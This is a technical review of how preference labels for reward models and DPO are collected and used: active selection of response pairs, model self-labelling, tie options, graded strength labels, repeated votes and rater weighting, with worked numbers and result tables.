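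Uncertainty sampling uses most of its labels on the hard pairs because their estimated differences are closest to zero. But the hard pairs have such short feature differences that a label on an easy pair provides almost 40 times as much Fisher information as a label on a hard one. Labels on the hard pairs also provide information about only two of the 15 directions. The other 13 therefore stay poorly measured, and the confidence intervals on many easy pairs remain wide.

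The researchers counted a pair as certified when its estimated difference exceeded its estimated uncertainty. After both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, their experimental-design algorithm had certified the most pairs and uncertainty sampling had certified by far the fewest. This measure favours their algorithm, which selects labels to separate the intervals around the estimated differences from zero. An uncertified pair can still be in the right order, so uncertainty sampling may have ranked many easy pairs correctly without enough data to certify them.

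The pool is artificial, but a real one could have the same structure. If a language model often produces two drafts that differ only in their closing sentence, many near-ties will be pairs of this kind. An algorithm that keeps selecting these pairs will learn little about accuracy or tone.

### Selecting pairs with a wide gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of responses with large differences in predicted score made the best training data. For each prompt, 30 language models write a response, and a set of small reward models estimates each response's score and uncertainty. A selection rule picks two of the responses, and a large language model rates each from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. The response with the higher average is labeled as preferred, and the team retrains the reward models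 before the next batch of prompts.

The team then trained a separate reward model and a DPO model on each finished dataset. The table shows the gains over the untrained starting model. That model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and averaged 0.506 on four tests of language models.

| Rule | Pair selected | Reward-model gain | Language-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.278 | 0.046 |
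| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference probability | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| DTS | Two responses that are both likely to be the best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its strongest rival | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst after judging all 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| DRTS | One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest difference that is still plausible | 0.339 | 0.120 |
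| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model | 0.100 | 0.137 |

The team treats differences of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and 0.008 on the language-model tests as meaningful. Its two proposed rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, beat random selection on both. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by either rule produced better language models than 60,000 random pairs. Selection reduced the data needed by much less for reward models, which took about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection.

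DeltaUCB is almost the exact opposite of Zhao and Jun's rule. It selects the pair with the largest value of

|Δ̂| + width,

where the width comes from the uncertainty of the two individual scores. Zhao and Jun's rule maximises width − |Δ̂|. Both favour uncertain pairs, but DeltaUCB also favours a large estimated difference, while Zhao and Jun's rule favours a small one. Of the three pairs of email drafts, DeltaUCB would select C, the pair with the clear winner.

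Their different goals explain part of this conflict. Zhao and Jun want every pair in a pool in the right order, so they need labels on pairs whose order is still in doubt. Melikidze and colleagues want a dataset that trains good models, and DPO seems to learn better from pairs with clear differences, as the experiments with filtered datasets also suggest.

DTS and MaxMinLCB tend to pair two strong responses, so a reward model trained on their pairs gets few examples of bad responses and may not learn to recognise them. The reward-model results therefore don't show that near-ties in themselves make poor training data. A fairer test would include close pairs at every level of quality. InfoMax comes closer to that because, for a given width, the preference probability is most uncertain when Δ̂ is near zero. It did about as well as random selection for reward models, but worse for DPO.

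DeltaQwen shows that a wide gap isn't enough to train a good reward model. It always labels the larger model's response as preferred, so it needs no judge. It produced the best DPO scores but by far the worst reward model, perhaps because the reward model learned to recognise the styles of the two models. Random selection did fairly well for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that reward models benefit from variety.

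### Using the model's own labels

An algorithm can also send raters only the pairs it is uncertain about and label the rest itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) applies this idea to DPO in a method called ADPO. When the model is confident about a pair, ADPO records the response with the higher implicit reward as the winner and trains on that label. On an existing dataset of about 62,000 pairs, ADPO needed about half as many human labels as ordinary DPO and scored 0.35 points higher on a group of standard tests.

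In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, an uncertainty threshold, Γ, controls how often ADPO requests a human label. A larger Γ led to more requests, which suggests that the algorithm requests a label when the estimated reward difference is below Γ. If so, people label the near-ties and the model labels the rest. ADPO did better than DPO at every threshold of 1.5 or more. A version that ignores the high-confidence pairs instead of labelling them had a significantly lower average score, so ADPO's performance depends on the model's own labels as well as on which pairs people label.

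A wrong label from the model reinforces the model's mistake. Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer the first response, but the model scores the second 2 points higher, which gives the first only a 0.12 probability of being preferred. Human labels would, on average, pull the score difference towards the first response with a strength of 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61. The model's own label pulls it the other way with a strength of 0.12. The training loss on that pair falls and the model becomes more confident, so the pair is even less likely to be sent to a person for labelling. Labels on other pairs can still correct the mistake if they change the model's scores enough.

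Correct labels from the model contain no wrong clicks, but they make every preference look unanimous and so inflate the estimated difference.

Ji and colleagues prove that a related algorithm needs a limited number of human labels, however many pairs it is given. The limit grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the smallest difference in reward between a best response and a worse one. The algorithm leaves the model unchanged when it is confident, so the proof doesn't cover training on the model's own labels.

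Xu and colleagues' method, COACT, includes a check for confident mistakes. The language model answers each question eight times, and the most common answer becomes the chosen response and the rarest the rejected one. COACT treats the label as confident, and normally keeps it, if the most common answer appears often enough. A threshold of four or five out of eight worked best. Each round also has a budget of 300 labels from an outside judge. Part of it goes to the questions with the least agreement, and the rest to confident pairs whose questions are unlike those the model has already got right. In the last round on GSM8K, 83 per cent of the labels that COACT checked in this second group were wrong. When the researchers instead checked the confident pairs with the least agreement, 70 per cent were wrong.

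The judge in the main tests was GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, which had access to the correct answers. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B before training and after four rounds.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Random questions | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Least certain preference | 37.3% | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| Uncertain preference and high entropy | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
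| COACT, judge's labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| COACT, complete | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

COACT's advantage comes from the extra labels the model gives itself and the new practice questions it writes. With only the judge's labels, COACT did worse on all three tests than the rule that combines uncertain preferences with high entropy. The comparison rules received no extra labels, so the results don't show that COACT chooses better questions.

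The model's own labels can also do harm early in training. After one round on MATH, COACT reached 8.5 per cent, while training on random questions reached 11.4 per cent. Xu and colleagues suspect that the untrained model was too weak to label its own answers reliably.

Selecting the pairs on which the model's preference was least certain beat random selection in four of six comparisons across two language models. The questions in these comparisons had clear answers, like the addition problem discussed earlier, so the result supports asking about pairs that are close for the model, but not pairs that are close for people.

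### Simulated answers and human answers

In the main tests by Shen, Zhao and Jun, Melikidze, Xu and their colleagues, the answers came from a reward model, a language model or an existing dataset, not from people labelling pairs as the algorithm chose them. These sources make large experiments affordable, but they leave out human behaviour that could change which selection rule works best.

A person may label a close pair differently from one day to the next, but HH-RLHF records only one label for each pair. An algorithm that queried the same pair ten times would get the same label each time and might estimate that the preference was strong. Tests on this dataset therefore can't show whether a second label on a near-tie is more useful than a first label on another pair.

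Labels from a gold reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response also leave out the guesses people make when they can't see a difference. A test that uses these labels would therefore overstate the value of entropy selection, which fills its batches with close pairs.

By contrast, leaving wrong clicks out of a simulation favours rules that select pairs with large differences, because wrong clicks destroy more information on clear pairs. The ranking of the rules could therefore change in either direction with real raters, depending on whether the raters guess more often than they misclick.

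Raters can also get tired, and the selection rule affects how quickly. Random selection mixes easy and difficult pairs, while uncertainty sampling could give a person 500 difficult ones in a row. If this made the person careless, the error rate might rise on every pair in the batch. Tests with simulated raters miss this effect because a simulated rater's accuracy doesn't fall as it labels more pairs.

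Close pairs may also take longer to judge, but these tests count labels rather than hours. At the speeds in the tilted-bars experiment that Xing reanalysed, people could label only about 640 ties in the time they needed to label 1,000 clear pairs, though the ratio for text could be quite different.

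## Experiments with tie options, strength scales and repeated labels

Developers can also let raters report a tie, ask them how much better one response is, or ask several raters about the same pair. The benefit depends on what raters would have done otherwise and on whether the training loss handles the extra answers correctly.

### What raters do without a tie option

A model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 softens Luce's threshold rule. The rater perceives the reward difference Δ plus a random error, and reports a tie if the perceived difference lies between −log θ and log θ. If the error has the distribution that Bradley–Terry assumes, the probabilities are

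P(first) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + θ),

P(second) = 1 / (1 + θe^Δ),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)e^Δ / [(e^Δ + θ)(1 + θe^Δ)].

With θ = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. When two responses are equally good, raters report a tie a third of the time if θ = 2 and two thirds of the time if θ = 5.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens when such raters have no tie option. They assume that anyone who would have reported a tie picks a response at random. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced choices then gives the estimate

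Δ̂ = Δ + log [(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))].

The second term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the estimate is too close to zero, but the order of the responses stays the same. The error never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. Relative to Δ, the error is largest near ties. With θ = 5, a very small difference is estimated at 56 per cent of its true size.

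The table uses θ = 5. The estimates for guessing also hold if each tie counts as half a vote for each side.

| Δ | Raters who report a tie | Estimate if they have to guess | Estimate if the developer drops ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 19% | 2.15 | 4.40 |

Dropping the ties has the opposite effect, because the remaining answers come from raters who perceived a large difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* discards ties on the grounds that decisive answers are the most informative about which side is better. That is true per decisive answer, but developers also pay for the ties. At Δ = 1, they would have to ask roughly 240 questions to get 100 decisive answers.

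Davidson's tie model instead keeps the odds between the two decisive answers at e^Δ, so dropping ties wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate. The bias therefore depends on how people come to report a tie.

The value of a tie option also depends on whether raters guess without one. In Rao and Kupper's model, a rater who would have reported a tie still perceives a small difference. If raters choose by that difference, forced choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there is no bias. When two responses are exactly tied and θ = 5, the Fisher information about Δ is 0.23 per answer with a tie option, 0.08 if raters without one guess, and 0.25 if they choose by the difference they perceive. Offering a tie option therefore triples the information if raters would otherwise guess and reduces it by about 7 per cent if they wouldn't, provided the loss function models ties correctly.

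In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) left out the tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences. Their raters also scored each response separately from 1 to 5. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the comparison still favoured one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. The team takes this as evidence that comparisons detect differences that separate scores miss.

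Guessing could produce a similar figure. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the team averaged the three most similar answers. If every rater tossed a coin between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other, the rounded average would favour one side 25 per cent of the time with three raters and 62.5 per cent with four. With five it always would, because at least three must agree. For the same reason, the rise in kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 after selecting the most similar answers is weak evidence of how well the raters agreed.

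A language model judge can give equal scores to responses that differ in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67 per cent of pairs tied. When GPT-5 directly compared the responses in 3,662 pairs with tied scores but a known better response, it named a winner 97.9 per cent of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent. Accuracy was 66.3 per cent for the smallest differences and 94.1 per cent for the largest. GPT-5 could also have answered "tie", so the improvement came from comparing the responses side by side. People may behave differently, but two equal scores do not necessarily mean that a rater is indifferent.

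### Training on reported ties

Few public datasets contain ties reported by people, so Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to judge whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama-3-70B labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2-72B labelled 3,553. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, with either ordinary DPO or a version that models ties. Responses from the tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won clearly when every pair was a tie.

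In that last case, ordinary DPO trains only on choices between responses that the labelling model rated equal, while the tie-aware loss just trains the model to keep their scores close. The result suggests that treating ties as wins does harm. Testing whether ties are worth collecting would require a comparison with training that leaves them out.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from datasets without ties by adding a correction to the DPO loss. With θ = 5, the accuracy of a very small model rose from 53.3 to 60.4 per cent. This is puzzling because the bias they derive doesn't change the order of any pair. As the paper describes the algorithm, it corrects the model's current reward difference before computing the loss, which would shrink the trained differences a second time. A true difference of 1 would become 0.33, compared with 0.58 without the correction. But the correction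 also makes the gradient from each label 1.8 times as large when the model scores both responses equally, so the small model may have learned faster during its single pass over the data.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's into DPO. In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse but not these versions. That may explain why some developers discard such pairs. Chen and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers applied DPO only to pairs in which the chosen response was rated "better" or "significantly better".

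*When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) claims that when labellers can report ties and training accounts for them, labels from small language models produce better results than forced choices from large models or human experts. The paper concludes that respecting the limit of what a labeller can distinguish matters more than using a more capable labeller.

Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison in which only the answer options change. A small model with a tie option and an expert forced to choose also differ in their abilities, their preferences and the loss used to train on their labels. If the expert could report ties too, it might well do better than the small model again. The finding is still plausible for DPO, because close pairs seem to harm DPO more than they harm reward models.

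The method also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". A reward difference of zero doesn't distinguish between the two, but the distinction is useful for training a language model. A developer could use it to limit the imitation step in Pang and colleagues' method to pairs in which both responses are good.

Ties can also teach a model to ignore irrelevant features. Suppose two replies are equally good but one is 200 words longer. If half the labels favour each reply, the loss is lowest when the extra words add nothing to the score, so training pushes the weight on length towards zero even though each label is random. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* develops this idea for "spurious" features, which correlate with quality in the training data but may not do so later. It proves, under a stability assumption, that adding ties can markedly reduce the weight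 on such features. Its experiment with a language model uses choices between two hotels.

Near-copies would be useless for this purpose because they don't differ on the features the model should ignore. The ties also have to be real. If hurried raters consider a fluent answer with the wrong dose equal to a correct one, the model learns from their labels that the dose doesn't matter. In a discussion of tie training, one author accepts that the method is limited to what careful judges can see, but argues that it can still make the model rely less on features that impress only hasty judges.

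Ties can also reduce the number of comparisons needed for a ranking. *Low-Cost Preference Judgment via Ties* reports that allowing them reduced this number dramatically in simulations of ranking web documents. Suppose 100 documents fall into four groups, and the documents within each group are equal in quality. An algorithm can compare each new document with one member of a group, add it to that group if they tie, and try another group if they don't. This takes about two comparisons per document, or 200 in total, compared with about 660 for a complete ranking. However, the method assumes that ties are transitive. They aren't for a rater with a threshold, so the contents of each group could depend on which document the algorithm used for comparison.

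### Asking how much better

Many datasets record a grade such as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Training commonly uses the grade in one of four ways. The first two use it as the margin or the soft label in the losses described earlier. The third turns it into a weight m, so that strong preferences count more. The loss is then −m · log σ(Δ), where Δ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The fourth treats the grades as ordered categories and divides the possible reward differences into bands, one for each grade.

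*Beyond Binary Preferences* takes the last approach. It models the probability of "slightly better" as σ(ζ₂ − Δ) − σ(ζ₁ − Δ), where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the edges of that label's band, and fits the edges along with the scores. This extends Rao and Kupper's model, which has only one edge, log θ, on each side.

The table shows how strongly one label pulls two equal scores apart and where that pull stops, if it does. The band edges in the last column are illustrative.

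| Grade | Margin 1, 2, 3 | Weight 1, 2, 3 | Soft label 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | Bands starting at 0.5, 1.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.25, stops at 1.1 | 0.44, stops at 1.0 |
| Better | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.35, stops at 1.7 | 0.77, stops at 2.25 |
| Much better | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45, stops at 2.9 | 0.95 |

When the loss uses a margin or a weight, a single "slightly better" label on a near-tie keeps pushing the rewards of the two responses apart. Soft labels and bands stop pushing once the difference in reward fits the grade, so they suit a developer who needs the size of reward differences better.

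Weights also change whose preferences win. Suppose six programmers find a one-line answer slightly better and four beginners find the full explanation much better. If every label counts equally, the one-line answer wins 6 to 4. If "slightly better" has a weight of 1 and "much better" a weight of 3, it loses 6 to 12. A developer might want that result, but should choose it deliberately.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the ordinary loss with margin and weighted losses on a 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the weighted loss scored 92.7. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the ordinary loss scored 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the weighted loss 93.7. These gains are small, and the test has only 2,985 questions. The experiment also provides little evidence about near-ties, because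 RewardBench checks only the order of responses and the team had removed the 22 per cent of samples whose average grade rounded to zero.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested all four methods in 12 comparisons, covering three smaller language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Ordered categories with symmetric bands came first in 7 of them and averaged 71.1 per cent, against 69.4 for weights, 69.1 for margins and 66.8 for soft labels. The best of the older methods varied from case to case. Weights had no clear advantage over margins, although they did in the experiment with the larger model.

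The ordered-category model also made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a model that ignored the grades. When it was wrong, it scored the worse response only 0.5 points higher on average, compared with 3.8 for the other model. The paper presents this 87 per cent reduction as better calibration, but the method penalises large band edges, which keeps all score differences small, including the wrong ones. The fall in the number of errors is therefore the more convincing result.

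### When raters use the grades differently

One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people interpret the same question differently, and in HelpSteer3 the ratings from one vendor clustered much closer to zero than the rest. Suppose a cautious rater's bands are twice as wide as a colleague's. "Slightly better" then means a difference of 1 to 3 from the cautious rater and 0.5 to 1.5 from the colleague, and a model with a single set of bands can't fit both. Separate bands for each rater would help, but they require rater identities and enough labels from each person.

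*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested the effect of noise by randomly moving between a quarter and all of the grades one step up or down. The average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 without noise, and scores on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, also changed little. The paper attributes this to the learned bands, which it says absorb systematic biases.

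The test did not include such biases, however. Each grade was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors mostly cancelled, whereas a cautious rater always errs in the same direction. The shifts also never reversed a preference, since "slightly better" could become "equal" or "better" but not "slightly worse". Random grades, which can reverse a preference, did much more damage. The study tested only its own method under noise, so margins or weights might have performed equally well.

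In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues state that individual raters can exaggerate or understate without lasting harm, as long as their grades, converted to numbers, average out to the true preference probability. They call this condition marginal unbiasedness and connect it to the wisdom of crowds. The condition is easy to violate. For example, 60 per cent of raters might call the first response slightly better, while the rest call the second slightly better. If the developer converts these grades to 0.75 and 0.25, the average is 0.55 instead of 0.6.

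### More votes or more pairs

If each of three raters independently picks the better response with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three independent raters each choose the better response with probability p, their majority vote is correct 64.8 per cent of the time for p = 0.6 and 97.2 per cent for p = 0.9. The two extra votes therefore help less on near-ties, where single labels are least accurate. Reaching 95 per cent accuracy by majority vote takes about 9 votes if each rater is right 75 per cent of the time, 65 votes at 60 per cent and 270 at 55 per cent.

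Annotators could give the same number of labels to new pairs instead of relabeling old ones. By the measure used earlier for flipped labels, a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² times as much as a perfect one.

| Accuracy of one rater | One label | Majority of three on one pair | Three labels on three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.92 |

In both rows, labeling new pairs works better than repeating labels on the same pair. A majority vote of three is worth at most 2.25 single labels because it discards the minority vote. Training on all three votes separately avoids this loss, but the votes still describe one pair, and new pairs usually provide more variety.

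Repeated labels become more worthwhile if pairs are expensive to prepare, for example because experts write the prompts. With raters who are right 60 per cent of the time, three votes are the better choice once preparing a pair costs more than about 0.7 labels. With raters who are right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 4 labels. Asking the third rater only if the first two disagree gives the same majority with an average of 2.5 votes at 60 per cent and 2.2 at 90 per cent, which lowers both thresholds.

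Majority labels also exaggerate reward differences. A 60–40 pair looks like 65–35, which raises the estimated Δ from 0.41 to 0.61. For a 90–10 pair, the estimate rises from 2.2 to 3.5. Repeated votes are therefore most useful in test sets, where each label should be right, and for finding pairs on which groups of raters disagree. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using a language model's ratings to identify ambiguous pairs, which could help decide which pairs should get extra votes.

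This arithmetic assumes that raters err independently. Suppose half the pairs are easy and 90 per cent of raters get them right, while the other half contain a plausible falsehood and only 30 per cent get them right. A single rater is right 60 per cent of the time on average. A majority of three is right on 97.2 per cent of the easy pairs and 21.6 per cent of the hard ones, an average of 59.4 per cent. Adding more votes would bring the average down towards 50 per cent.

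Language models used as judges often share errors in this way. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that adding more judges doesn't necessarily add independent measurements. A majority vote of eight untrained judges predicted human labels less well than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. The judges also differed widely in how often they declared ties.

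Wu recommends other checks, such as small tournaments that test whether a rater's preferences are consistent. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has contradicted themselves. The three questions also cover three pairs instead of one. But a rater who answers at random produces such a cycle only a quarter of the time, so one tournament without a cycle is weak evidence of consistency.

### Choosing and weighting raters

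In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that less reliable raters are often more informative than more reliable ones. They assume that a rater chooses the first response with probability σ(βΔ), where a higher β means fewer mistakes, and that each rater's β is known beforehand. For each pair, their algorithm calculates how accurate its estimate of the reward weights would be, on average, after an answer from each rater, and asks the rater whose answer would help most.

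As in Xing's model, the information about Δ is β²p(1 − p). For a pair with Δ = 0.4, this is 0.24 for a rater with β = 1, 2.7 for β = 6 and only 0.13 for β = 20. The rater with β = 20 nearly always picks the better response, so their answers reveal little about how much better it is. That rater is still the best of the three for a developer who needs only the order.

The result also depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. A rater with a low β errs more often on close pairs, so the error rate shows how large the difference between the options is. Clicking the wrong box at a fixed rate gives no information about that difference, so lower reliability is not an advantage in itself.

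*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, calls choosing pairs and raters together dual active learning. The D-optimal rule extends to this case, with a score of β²p(1 − p)s², where s is the standard error of the estimated Δ. Among the email pairs used earlier to compare scoring rules, pair B is a near-tie between very different drafts, and pair C has a clear winner. On pair B, the score is 1.74 for a careful rater with β = 2 and 0.11 for a less careful one with β = 0.5. On pair C, the scores are 0.003 and 0.05. The careful rater should therefore label pair B, and if someone has to label pair C, the less careful rater is the better choice.

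In practice, developers have to estimate reliability from the labels. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability, infer the most likely true labels, and give pairs with high agreement more weight in training. They report better results than widely used methods.

Weighting votes matters when raters differ greatly in accuracy. If one rater is right 90 per cent of the time and two are right 60 per cent, a simple majority is right 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than using the best rater alone. The best weights for independent votes are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. This gives 2.2 for the first rater and 0.4 for each of the others, so the first rater's vote always decides the label.

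An algorithm that estimates raters' reliability from their agreement with others will treat a beginner among experienced programmers as unreliable. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements to style or unclear prompts, so this may affect many raters who made no mistake. Giving more weight to unanimous pairs has a similar effect, because it reduces the weight of both near-ties and pairs on which two groups want different things.

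*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali et al., 2026) weights each training pair by how confident a weak language model is about it. With 20 per cent of the human labels, this method beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them. The result fits the evidence that DPO does better on clear pairs, but a weak model can also be confident for bad reasons, such as a preference for long answers.

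### Response times

Response times might reveal the strength of a preference without an extra question. The training method *ResponseRank* is designed to learn from signals such as response times and agreement between raters, but the paper warns that both are often noisy and confounded.

With text, differences in reading time could easily hide the signal. In the tilted-bars experiment, ties took only 0.8 seconds longer than the clearest pairs, about the time it takes to read three words at 240 words a minute. Comparing times only within one rater's answers, and only between pairs of similar length, would remove part of the problem, but it wouldn't correct for breaks a rater takes during a comparison.
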